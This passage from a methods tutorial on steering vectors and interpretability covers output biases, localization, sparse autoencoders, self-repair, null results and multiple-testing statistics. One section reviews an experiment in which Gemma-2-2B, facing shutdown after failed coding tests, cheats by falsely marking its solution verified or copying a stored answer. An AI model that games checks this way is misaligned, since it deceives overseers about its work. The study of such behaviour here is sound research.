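A reversal can fail even when the causal claim is correct. If a model marks plural nouns with a feature and leaves singular nouns unmarked, as Pythia-70M seems to, a singular noun's representation contains no plural feature to subtract.

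### Pushing the output directly

Since a steering vector normally stays in the running sum, part of its effect can reach the output without any further processing. If W_U is the final matrix, that part changes the logits by approximately

Δz = α W_U v

This calculation ignores the rescaling step before the matrix. A researcher can do it before running the model to check whether v already favours the expected answer.

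*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested whether vectors that make a reasoning model backtrack, meaning stop and reconsider, just promote words such as *wait*. Vectors taken from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack but did not favour such words when multiplied by the final matrix. Vectors from later layers did favour them but were worse at steering. The base model's vectors therefore don't work by promoting these words directly, though middle layers could still turn them into a preference for *wait*.

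Testing the edit on unrelated questions also detects output bias that the edit causes indirectly. Lindsey used this test to rule out a general push towards "yes" in Claude Opus 4.1. The same concept vectors did not raise the rate of "yes" on other yes-or-no questions that the model normally answers with "no".

The two kinds of check can disagree. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the vector trained to improve detection of injected concepts contains a generic "yes" component, which becomes prominent several layers after the vector is added. False positives hardly increased, so a uniform push towards "yes" cannot account for the improvement, even though the component looks like an output bias.

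### A repair that was a label bias

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how an output bias can produce complete success on the target task. Their models read a premise and a hypothesis, then label the pair "entailment" or "contradiction". For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

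Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was almost perfect on the two families of rules whose answer is always "entailment". On the two families whose answer is always "contradiction", it got none of 4,957 items right, because it answered "entailment" to nearly everything.

Yuan and Vlachos averaged the activations from successes and from failures at layer 13 of 16, and steered along the difference. When they applied the vector only to the failing rules, Llama and three other models reached 100% on those rules with no new errors elsewhere. The vector couldn't have caused errors elsewhere because it was applied only to the failing rules. Any vector built by sorting activations by the model's answer is also suspect, and this one may simply make the model more likely to write "contradiction", which is all that success on these rules requires.

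Their test, called *Cross-Rule Transfer*, has four steps:

1. Find rule families on which the unsteered model is already at least 95% accurate.
2. Apply the vector to every item in those families, with no switch to turn it off.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, and count how many new errors consist of the label the vector was meant to produce.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, classify the edit as a repair of the model's reasoning. If it falls and the errors are mostly that label, classify the edit as a label bias.

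Llama labelled 498 of 500 entailment items correctly before steering (99.6%). With the vector applied, it labelled 202 correctly (40.4%) and the other 298 as contradictions.

Further controls support the diagnosis. Steering only at the token where Llama writes its label gave the full repair, while steering only during the reasoning before it gave none. Adding a constant to the label's logit also exactly matched the vector's accuracy on three other benchmarks (50%, 29% and 46%). This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both edits made Llama answer "contradiction" to every question, and any edit that did so would get the same scores.

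Random vectors and perpendicular vectors of the same length had no effect, so the usual control would have made the repair look specific. But a vector built from shuffled success and failure labels also "repaired" every contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the remaining difference still pointing along the axis between the two labels.

The second model in the transfer test, Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct, did not qualify because its accuracy on the entailment rules was 45.2% before steering, below the 95% threshold, so it had no competence for steering to remove. Steering raised its accuracy to 74.2%. Qwen's vector pushed towards "entailment", the right answer to all of these items, so either a label bias or a real repair could explain the improvement. Yuan and Vlachos present Qwen only as a comparison of direction. The full four-step result therefore rests on one 1-billion-parameter model,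 although accuracy also fell to 35.4% when they repeated the test with sentences from MNLI, a widely used dataset of more natural text.

The choice of steering strength is another problem. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restored accuracy on contradictions without destroying it on entailments. But in their sweep, accuracy was 100% at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 when the vector was always applied. It was 69.6% without steering and 68.3% at 1.5, the strength they chose. The unsteered score matches the one for the full mixture of entailments and contradictions. If the sweep is correct, a weaker version of the same vector would have passed their test.

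That still wouldn't make it a repair, because a constant shift can fix a model that already distinguishes the two cases but has a badly placed threshold. Suppose Llama's log-odds for "entailment" over "contradiction" are 6 on true entailments and 2 on contradictions, so it answers "entailment" to both. Subtracting 3 everywhere gives 3 and −1, and every answer is right. Subtracting 7 gives −1 and −5, and every answer is "contradiction". A failure in step 4 is informative, but a pass is compatible with both explanations. It would help to sweep the logit bias over a range of strengths too, and see whether the steering vector ever does better.

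Some biases pass this test because they don't favour a fixed label. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. The vector instead favours whichever answer was already more probable, right or wrong. It would look harmless or even helpful on tasks the model already does well, so the test must include questions where the wrong answer starts out more probable.

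A similar check can distinguish a representation of the truth from one of the model's own verdict. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports a subspace in three models that seemed to represent whether a sum was correct, because editing it could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. On held-out sums, a probe for the true answer performed at chance, while a probe for the model's verdict was perfectly accurate.

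### The same effort at other locations

Researchers often choose a layer or attention head because it seems to hold some information, then edit it and treat a successful edit as confirmation that it does. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning against this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used noise-based activation patching to estimate where GPT-J stores each of 652 facts, then rewrote the facts by changing the weights of one MLP layer at a time. If patching showed where a fact was stored, edits should have worked best at that layer.

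At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between the patching effect and the success of the edit. In most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%. The editing method scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation left for patching to explain. Because editing worked at nearly every layer, its success can't have been a sign of where the facts were. In one variant of the task, they did find a relation between patching and editing, but always choosing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the patching results to choose one.

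Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made a stricter comparison by searching for the best possible edit at each location. They started from a known method for making a model more truthful, which uses a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to predict whether an answer is true. The method treats the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the location of truthfulness. It then steers the model by adding the average difference between activations for true and false answers at those heads.

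With these ordinary vectors, the 16 chosen heads did much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors, so a head with a poor probe may also have received a noisy vector. The random heads could therefore have done worse because of their vectors rather than their location.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits. Their objective raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and the edit at each layer took the form

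r_new = r + (a·o) Σ W_h b_h

Here r is the running sum after the layer, o is the combined output of its heads, W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the running sum, and a and b are trained. Setting b_h to zero for all but the chosen heads restricts where the edit writes. The score was truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, as rated by judge models, so refusing to answer didn't raise it.

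Trained edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but trained edits at random heads were often just as good. Without the comparison to random heads, the first result would have been the strongest evidence for a location that an edit could provide. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random, and five of them matched the full training, although none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

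They conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour. This seems right for optimised edits, because all heads write into the same running sum, so a trained vector can affect the later layers from many locations. The single-head result is a little less striking than it sounds, because only b is restricted to one head. The strength of the edit can still depend, through a, on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

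The chosen heads may still be relevant to truthfulness, because they kept a small advantage when the metric was the probability of fixed multiple-choice answers instead of the quality of generated text. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one older model. A swap that inserts only natural activations is a better test of location, because swapping a head that carries no information about truth can't transfer any.

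The experiment also shows why a control needs as much training or searching as the edit itself.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The problem of many locations has a counterpart within a single layer. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't reveal which direction represents a concept, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For a small edit, the change in the logits is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to the activation. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

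J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing. With two dimensions and J = (1, 0), for example, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) both change the output by 2.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a v₀ that has no effect on the output for any of the prompts, even though J differs from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of such directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts. This measures which directions the model uses on those prompts, not which ones would affect the output if edited, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown the two to be the same.

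Their experiments test the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B by adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness. Classifiers scored the resulting text, and the average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which counts as negligible. But the random vectors had length 1 and the steering vectors were unscaled averages, so the random vectors may have been small relative to the steering vectors.

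The result was different when they measured logits and used perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering had, whereas a vector with no effect on the model would not have moved them at all.

Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless interpret these logits as evidence of equivalence, because v + v₀ produced logits closer to those of v than a random vector of the same length did. Geometry alone predicts this. If two perpendicular vectors both have length L, adding the second to the first moves it by L, while replacing the first with the second moves it by √2 L. The expected ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, if the logits respond equally to both directions. For Qwen, the measured ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that a classifier for politeness can miss large changes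 in the output.

Even where the algebra applies, the ambiguity is limited, because all the equivalent vectors share the part that affects the output, (2, 0) in the example, and differ only in a part that has no effect on it. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found something similar for refusal. Vectors built by different methods worked through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer, agreed on a subset of important dimensions, and kept most of their effect after the researchers set 85% to 96% of the entries to zero.

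The evidence is mixed for the stronger claim that quite unrelated directions can have the same effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when they come from open-ended and from multiple-choice prompts. But in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, researchers trained three mutually perpendicular steering vectors for reasoning, and each new vector gave lower accuracy than the last, so those directions were not interchangeable. Whether v is *the* direction for a concept therefore needs to be tested case by case, by searching for a perpendicular vector that works as well.

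### Vectors that match no dictionary feature

Researchers can also check a vector's label against a sparse autoencoder, treating it as a dictionary of features with known meanings. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this for 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. If a steering vector encodes a concept, the feature for that concept should appear among the vector's strongest features. No combination of method and layer placed that feature in the top 20 more than 0.4% of the time, and none did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour and were almost perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

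Shukla infers that steering success and representation are disconnected. But a lookup can also fail because the dictionary is flawed, and there is evidence from the same model that this sometimes happens.

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) passed both a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and a vector of zeros through an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B-IT. The five strongest features were almost the same for both, and the first had a strength of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

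The reason is that an autoencoder's encoder computes something like

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and learns the constant b_enc to cancel components that all normal activations share. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so those components have already dropped out, and the constant is left with nothing to cancel. Making the vector longer doesn't bring them back. The function σ also turns negative values into zero, although a steering vector can work by reducing a feature. Of the features active in the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were stronger on the prompts that the vector pushes away from, and the encoder can't represent a reduction in any of them.

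Comparing the vector directly with each feature's direction avoids the problem of the constant, so Shukla's finding that the trained vectors are nearly perpendicular to the concept features is harder to dismiss on those grounds. But the comparison can still fail if the dictionary lacks the concept, if the concept is split among many narrow features, or if the right feature has the wrong label. Wrong labels seem to be common. In AxBench, which supplied many of Shukla's concepts, features chosen by label were much worse at detecting their concepts than features chosen by detection performance.

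*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found almost no correlation (φ = 0.08) between how well a set of dictionary features matched a model's activations and how much removing those features changed the answer. The paper suggests that the dictionary may miss features that matter causally, and that removing a well-matched feature may have little effect because the model has other routes to the same answer.

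A positive control could separate these explanations. The researcher first runs the lookup on ordinary activations from texts that clearly contain the concept. If the expected feature isn't among the top 20 there either, its absence from the steering vector's top 20 isn't evidence against the vector's label. For the remaining concepts, Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the activations from the two sets of prompts separately, then subtracting one list of feature values from the other. The autoencoder then receives the kind of input it was trained on, and the result can include negative values. If the feature appears in the ordinary activations but not in this result, the mismatch is evidence against the vector's label.

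## Reading a null result

When an edit at *man* leaves the verb unchanged, the model may not be using that representation of number. But four other explanations, including a failed edit, could also account for this result, and several can be true at once.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The edit did not change the representation | Read a later activation with a validation probe | Low completeness |
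| Other components made up for the change | Repeat the edit while holding later components at their unedited values | The output now changes |
| The metric was too coarse | Score the same runs by log-probability | The log-odds moved although the text did not |
| The sample was too small | Compare the confidence interval with the smallest effect of interest | The interval includes effects that would matter |
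| The model does not use the representation | All of the above | No other explanation fits |

The last explanation, that the model ignores the representation, is supported only by ruling out the other four. It is therefore only as strong as the weakest of the four checks used to rule them out.

### A readable direction that did not move wagers

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the *realization effect* from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still hold, and less risk once they have realised the loss, for example by selling the share. Walsh and Barkett described paper and realised gains and losses to 25 language models and asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. The models' answers depended on the description, but not in the way people's do.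 For example, realised losses raised the models' wagers.

They then looked for the difference between paper and realised outcomes inside Gemma 3 4B. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a direction by subtracting the average layer-18 activation for paper outcomes from the average for realised ones. The realised prompt had the higher projection onto this direction in 91.1% of 756 pairs of new prompts, and in 92.9% of 28 pairs written by a different model.

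For the causal test, they added this direction to the latest token's activation as Gemma answered 648 prompts about gambling and investing. The table compares each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt.

| Strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk level | Median change in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 |
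| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 |

If the direction controlled wagers, steering the opposite way should have had the opposite effect. Instead, the average wager rose slightly either way.

Walsh and Barkett also tested whether pairs that differed more in projection differed more in Gemma's unsteered answers. The correlation was 0.072 for wagers and 0.001 for risk levels. If the calculation used all 324 pairs among these prompts, the 95% interval for wagers runs from about −0.04 to 0.18, so any linear relation is weak. But a model could use the distinction without showing this correlation. If it treats an account as either open or closed, it will respond the same way to a clear case and a very clear one.

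They conclude that Gemma has a direction representing whether an outcome is realised, but that this direction does not reliably control its choices. They think the most plausible reason is that the direction tracks the meaning of the prompt without affecting which number Gemma chooses. They doubt that the steering was too weak, because even weak steering should have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. This argument is not convincing without confidence intervals, which they don't report, because noise can hide the reversal of a small effect.

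It is also unclear how far the steering moved the representation. On the 648 test prompts, the average gap in projection between realised and paper outcomes was 137, a third of the gap on the prompts used to find the direction. The steering vector was normalised to length 1, then multiplied by the steering strength. If Walsh and Barkett measured the gap along the normalised vector, a strength of 50 covers 36% of it and 150 covers 109%. If they measured it along the difference vector before normalising, the same strengths are about 7 and 22 times the gap. So most of the steering may have been too weak, or all of it may have pushed the activation far outside its normal range. Steering also left the activations of earlier tokens unchanged, so information about whether the outcome was realised was still available to later layers from the prompt.

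The median is a coarse metric here. If steering raised one wager in ten by 100 francs and left the rest unchanged, the median change would be zero and the mean would be 10, which is close to the means in the table. Comparing the log-probabilities of high and low wagers could reveal smaller shifts. About a quarter of the prompts dropped out at each steering strength, mostly because they lacked a valid pair of answers, and steering affected the format of the answers.

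A *positive control* is a test that should produce an effect if the experiment works. For theirs, Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to label each situation REALIZED or PAPER. Steering at +100 raised the share of REALIZED answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. Both changes were small but in the expected directions. However, the control used a slightly different steering vector from the main test, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Gemma was also right only 52% of the time without steering, so the task was a poor measure of what the model represents.

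The experiment gives good reason not to use this vector to control Gemma's wagers. It doesn't show whether Gemma ignores the representation or the steering barely changed it, and Walsh and Barkett limit the null result to this layer and steering method.

### When other components make up for the change

An edit can succeed at its own layer and still have little effect because later components compensate for it, which researchers call *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual sentences. When one attention layer's output was replaced with its output from another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes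 together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Self-repair creates a gap between two measures of importance. The *total effect* of an edit is the change in the output when everything after the edit can respond. The *direct effect* is the change when every other component keeps its original value, so it includes only what the edited component writes straight to the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

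self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If an attention head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the model compensated fully, removing the head would have zero total effect, even if the model normally relies on that head for the answer.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Some of the self-repair came from the rescaling step before the final matrix. Removing a head usually makes the running sum smaller, so the model divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number and they count for more. By their rough estimate, this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

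Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components are already active before the edit. They call these components *counterweights* because they push against a signal in proportion to its strength, and so push less when an edit weakens it. In tests on four models judging statements true or false, the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. The difference from the earlier 30% may be due to the narrower task or the type of edit. The dispute makes little difference to reading a null result, because the total effect understates the component's normal contribution on either account.

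Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting an activation to zero does not always remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. Setting it to 0 takes it past the value for false statements, which reverses the signal when the statement is true and strengthens it when the statement is false. Both changes push the model towards "false", making it less accurate on true statements and more accurate on false ones, so the average change in accuracy could be close to zero.

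Steering may face similar resistance. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. They suggest this is why steering often needs large vectors, though they amplified the model's own contributions and did not test steering vectors.

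To check for compensation, a researcher can repeat the edit while holding the suspected components at their unedited values. Holding everything fixed would be a mistake for an edit at *man*, because the subject's number can reach the verb only through attention heads. A narrower edit can also avoid some of the compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing attention heads completely with removing their output only from the inputs of selected later heads. Backup heads contributed more only after complete removal. Compensation is usually incomplete, so the edit will often still change the log-probabilities even when the model's answer stays the same.

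### Suppressing a probe for cheating

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post about Gemma-2-2B on the forum LessWrong, is a smaller case. The site's automated check rejected the post under its rule against text written with a language model's help, so the results deserve extra caution. In the main scenario, the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat by changing a setting to falsely mark its solution as verified. Other versions let it cheat in other ways, such as copying a stored answer.

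The author trained a probe on the model's responses to distinguish cheating from honest attempts, then subtracted its direction from every token's activation at layer 20. Two Claude models judged the same responses for cheating:

| Condition | Sonnet 4.6, before and after | Opus 4.7, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False verification | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| False verification, steered towards calm and confidence | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
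| Stored answer, steered towards calm and confidence | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

The average change was zero according to Sonnet and −9 points according to Opus. Each condition had only 30 to 50 responses, so the 95% interval for a single change is about ±20 to 25 points. Averaging the three conditions narrows the interval only to about ±11 to 15 points, so Opus's ratings are still compatible with an average fall of 20 points, although the author argues that the average rules out a large, consistent reduction. The judges also disagree by 47 points about the first condition before any suppression, far more than the average effect being tested.

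In the same post, the author built another vector from stories about AI agents acting with or without authorisation. Steering with this vector, by contrast, changed the cheating rate in seven of nine tests, in one case from 20% at the negative strength to 72% at the positive one. The scenario can therefore register an effect, but this result is not a positive control for the suppression, because it used a different kind of edit at a different layer.

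The author attributes the difference to the type of edit, but the source of the directions is at least as plausible an explanation. The author argues that adding a vector works and subtracting a probe's direction doesn't, yet steering at the negative strength also subtracts a direction, and it lowered cheating from 65% to 20% in that test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains why the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction along which it changes. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the signal and n is unrelated variation. The best linear probe reads along (1, −1), because the subtraction cancels n. Removing that direction leaves (n + s/2, n + s/2). The probe now outputs zero, but a later layer that uses only the first number still receives half the signal.

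A probe may also have learned something other than its intended target. The author trained other probes to predict cheating before the response began. These probes scored an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when training and test data came from the same conditions, but only 0.49 to 0.52, which is chance, on a condition left out of training. They had apparently learned to recognise the conditions, which differed in how often the model cheated. If the suppressed direction had the same flaw, removing it would probably not affect cheating.

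### A positive control that can fail

The best positive control uses the same direction, layer and strength as the main test, on an outcome that the edit should easily change. If even that outcome doesn't change, the main result has no clear meaning.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, applied this rule to their own experiment. They tested whether a direction used to read a candidate answer from Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning also influences the model's choice. As a control, they steered towards a different candidate at the point where the model writes its final answer, but none of 400 answers changed. The same method had changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere, so the code was working. Following a rule they had set in advance, they declared the steering result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion.

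They then took the whole activation from just before the model mentioned one candidate and replaced it with the activation from before it mentioned another. The next mention switched to the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without an edit. The edit clearly affected the next mention, but Han and colleagues do not claim that the final answer is insensitive to it, because they had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as negligible.

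Null results from probes need a similar check. Before a wrong candidate was mentioned, Han and colleagues' probe identified the final answer in only 22.1% of cases, close to chance. They added a known signal for the right answer to the same activations and retrained the probe. Accuracy was 97.5% with the full signal, 31.7% with a tenth of it and 24.9% with a thirtieth. The probe could therefore detect fairly weak signals of that kind, though the model may encode the answer differently.

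The same idea can test a behavioural metric. A researcher could raise the log-odds of a refusal by a known amount, generate responses and see whether the judge detects the difference. If the judge misses a shift of the size the researcher cares about, its null results on steered text are uninformative.

### How small an effect the data rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest before seeing the data. An *equivalence test* then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that both tests succeed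 at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin set by that smallest effect.

Researchers can reasonably base the margin on the effect of changing the text. Suppose that replacing *man* with *men* raises the logit difference between *are* and *is* by 8, and the researcher decides that anything under a tenth of this is negligible. The margin is then ±0.8. If steering raises the logit difference by 0.2, the effect is not significantly different from zero with a standard error of either 0.3 or 0.6. With a standard error of 0.3, the 90% interval is −0.29 to 0.69, which lies within the margin, so the effect is negligible by this standard. With a standard error of 0.6, the interval is −0.79 to 1.19, which extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive.

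Estimating behavioural rates precisely requires large samples. When two rates are near 50%, a 90% interval of ±5 percentage points on their difference requires about 540 independent responses per condition, and ±10 points requires about 135. The cheating experiment had at most 50 per condition.

Very large samples have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with over 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect can differ significantly from zero, so it reports the narrowest margin that its data support. This is useful, but a margin chosen after seeing the data cannot establish that an effect is negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these margins "exclusion bounds" and treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is too wide to be useful.

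A null result reported as a count also needs a bound. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), steering changed none of 726 responses of one type, which puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.41%. The paper leaves open whether steering changes responses of another type, for which it had only 66 responses at each steering strength.

The wording of a null result can hide this distinction. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered six sizes of the Pythia model at eight stages of training, along directions that probes could read almost perfectly. Xun calls 43 of the 48 results "null-equivalent" because they fell within two standard deviations of the average effect of random directions of the same size. This means only that the test didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing equivalence. Xun also publishes the typical effect of the random directions for each model. In the largest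 model, they typically changed the gap between the answer's logit and its closest rival's by 0.033, which would change the odds between them by about 3%. Most researchers would consider an effect that small negligible. But this precision can't show whether the steering changed the represented property.

Suppose that after an edit along the number direction v, a probe at a later layer gives plural a probability of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for real plural subjects. Swapping in the whole activation from a plural sentence at the same place raises the logit difference by 6.5, so the experiment can detect an effect there. The edit along v raises it by only 0.2, with a 90% interval inside the preset margin of ±0.8, and holding the likely compensating heads at their unedited values makes no difference. This null result would be good evidence that the model makes little use of v at that layer on sentences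 like these. The model might still use v at another layer, or represent number along a different direction.

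## Combining primary and secondary metrics

The conclusion in that example was based on a probe reading, a whole-activation swap, a shift in logit difference and a test for compensation. A researcher who collects four measurements without a plan can usually find one that favours the claim. If the logit difference barely moves, they can present the probe reading as the main result, and if the probe doesn't respond either, they can present a few changed verbs instead.

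Drug companies have the same opportunity, because most clinical trials measure several outcomes, or *endpoints*. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, divides endpoints into primary, secondary and exploratory. Exploratory endpoints can suggest new hypotheses but generally don't support conclusions.

### The procedure in order

A test of whether a model uses a grammatical-number direction v could go as follows.

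1. Write a claim that a result could contradict, naming the model, the place and the inputs. For example: after subjects such as *the man in the park*, Llama-3.1-8B uses v at layer 8 to choose between *is* and *are*.
2. Name one primary metric that could refute the claim. Here it is the rise in the logit difference between *are* and *is*, minus the rise from a control direction of the same size. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.8, the claim passes when the 90% confidence interval lies above 0.8 and fails when it lies below. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.
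3. Place the manipulation checks before the primary metric. On calibration sentences, the edit should bring the validation probe to its usual reading for plural subjects, leave the number of nearby nouns alone and keep the activation close to natural ones. These checks must not use the verb, because a gate on the verb would assume the claim.
4. List the secondary metrics, each with the question it answers. The separate log-probabilities show whether *are* became more likely or *is* only became less likely. Generated sentences show whether a reader would notice the change, and KL divergence on unrelated sentences shows whether the edit did other damage.
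5. Freeze the pass marks, the controls, the exclusions and the consequence of each possible failure. Exclusions should depend only on unedited runs.
6. Run the test once on held-out sentences and report every metric.

For a claim of control, the written verb would be the primary metric and the probe could move to the secondary list.

A failed manipulation check leaves the claim untested rather than false. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how models store intermediate values in arithmetic, labels a gain of 6.4 points against a pass mark of 8.25 "unclear" and a probe that failed its own sanity check "unscorable". It also labels each result as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or a later analysis whose rule the researchers wrote down before seeing the outcome.

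*Preregistration* means recording the plan somewhere public, with a date, before the data exist. For *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), researchers fixed a decision margin of 0.05 before building any of the vectors it would apply to. They recorded later changes as dated amendments, each made before the calculation it affected, so readers can tell predictions from discoveries even though the plan changed.

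The plan should also say what happens after a failure. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of how models that take images and text use spatial facts, an edit had to meet seven requirements before the researchers would run the next causal experiments. The edit failed to meet all seven at either of the two candidate layers, so they didn't run those experiments. The edit also corrected no wrong answers. This wasn't one of the requirements, and the researchers reported it prominently without adding it to the rule afterwards. They also point out that the failure doesn't rule out a local mechanism.

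A pass threshold fixed in advance is useful only if a result could fail it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four criteria for an explanation of a small transformer that processes brackets, covering its outputs, its weights, the effects of patching and the effects of removing components. McCann had built the explanation from the trained model's own weights, so the weights were certain to match. The method for predicting the effects of patching and removal was also mathematically bound to agree with the measurements. Only the output criterion could fail, and it did, with a KL divergence 1.74 times the limit. McCann acknowledges that "three of four criteria passed" would have been true but almost meaningless. The other three criteria all failed on separately trained copies of the model, where they were not guaranteed to pass.

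### What each way of combining costs

Suppose an edit has no effect on anything, and a researcher tests five independent metrics at the 5% level. If any one of them is enough to accept the claim, the chance of a false pass is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

The FDA gives about a 22% chance of at least one false positive across ten endpoints, because it counts only errors in the drug's favour, which have a 2.5% chance per endpoint. Correlated metrics raise the overall chance less, and metrics from the same runs are usually correlated.

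The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5% error rate equally among the five tests, so each p-value has to be at most 0.01. The *Holm* procedure is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.2, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm (0.012 is below 0.0125, but 0.03 is above 0.0167). Both methods control the chance of any false positive, however the metrics are correlated.

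Requiring every metric to pass needs no correction for multiple testing, because there is only one way to succeed. But it reduces *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect. Three independent metrics with 80% power each will all pass only 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, so the test would miss almost half of all true claims. To get back to 80%, each metric needs about 93% power, which requires more data. The FDA does not accept a looser threshold on each endpoint as compensation, and advises against requiring more than two endpoints unless there is a strong clinical reason.

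A researcher can also test the metrics in a fixed order, each at the full 5% significance level, and stop at the first failure. This keeps the overall error rate at 5% without any correction. A false claim requires passing the test for the first metric in the list that has no real effect, and the chance of passing that test is at most 5%.

The drawback is that once one test fails, no later result can count as significant. In the FDA's example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001. The second result doesn't count, although it would have been significant under a Bonferroni correction. Counting it anyway would bring back the problem of having two chances to succeed.

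The table compares the rules for three independent metrics, each with a 5% error rate and 80% power before correction. (The Bonferroni power assumes normally distributed estimates.)

| Rule | False pass if no effect is real | Pass if all three effects are real |
|---|---|---|
| One primary metric | 5% | 80% |
| Any of the three | 14.3% | 99.2% |
| Any of the three, with Bonferroni | 4.9% | 96% |
| All three | 0.01%, rising to at most 5% if two effects are real | 51.2% |
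| Fixed order | 5% for any claim at all | 80% for the first, 64% for the second, 51.2% for the third |

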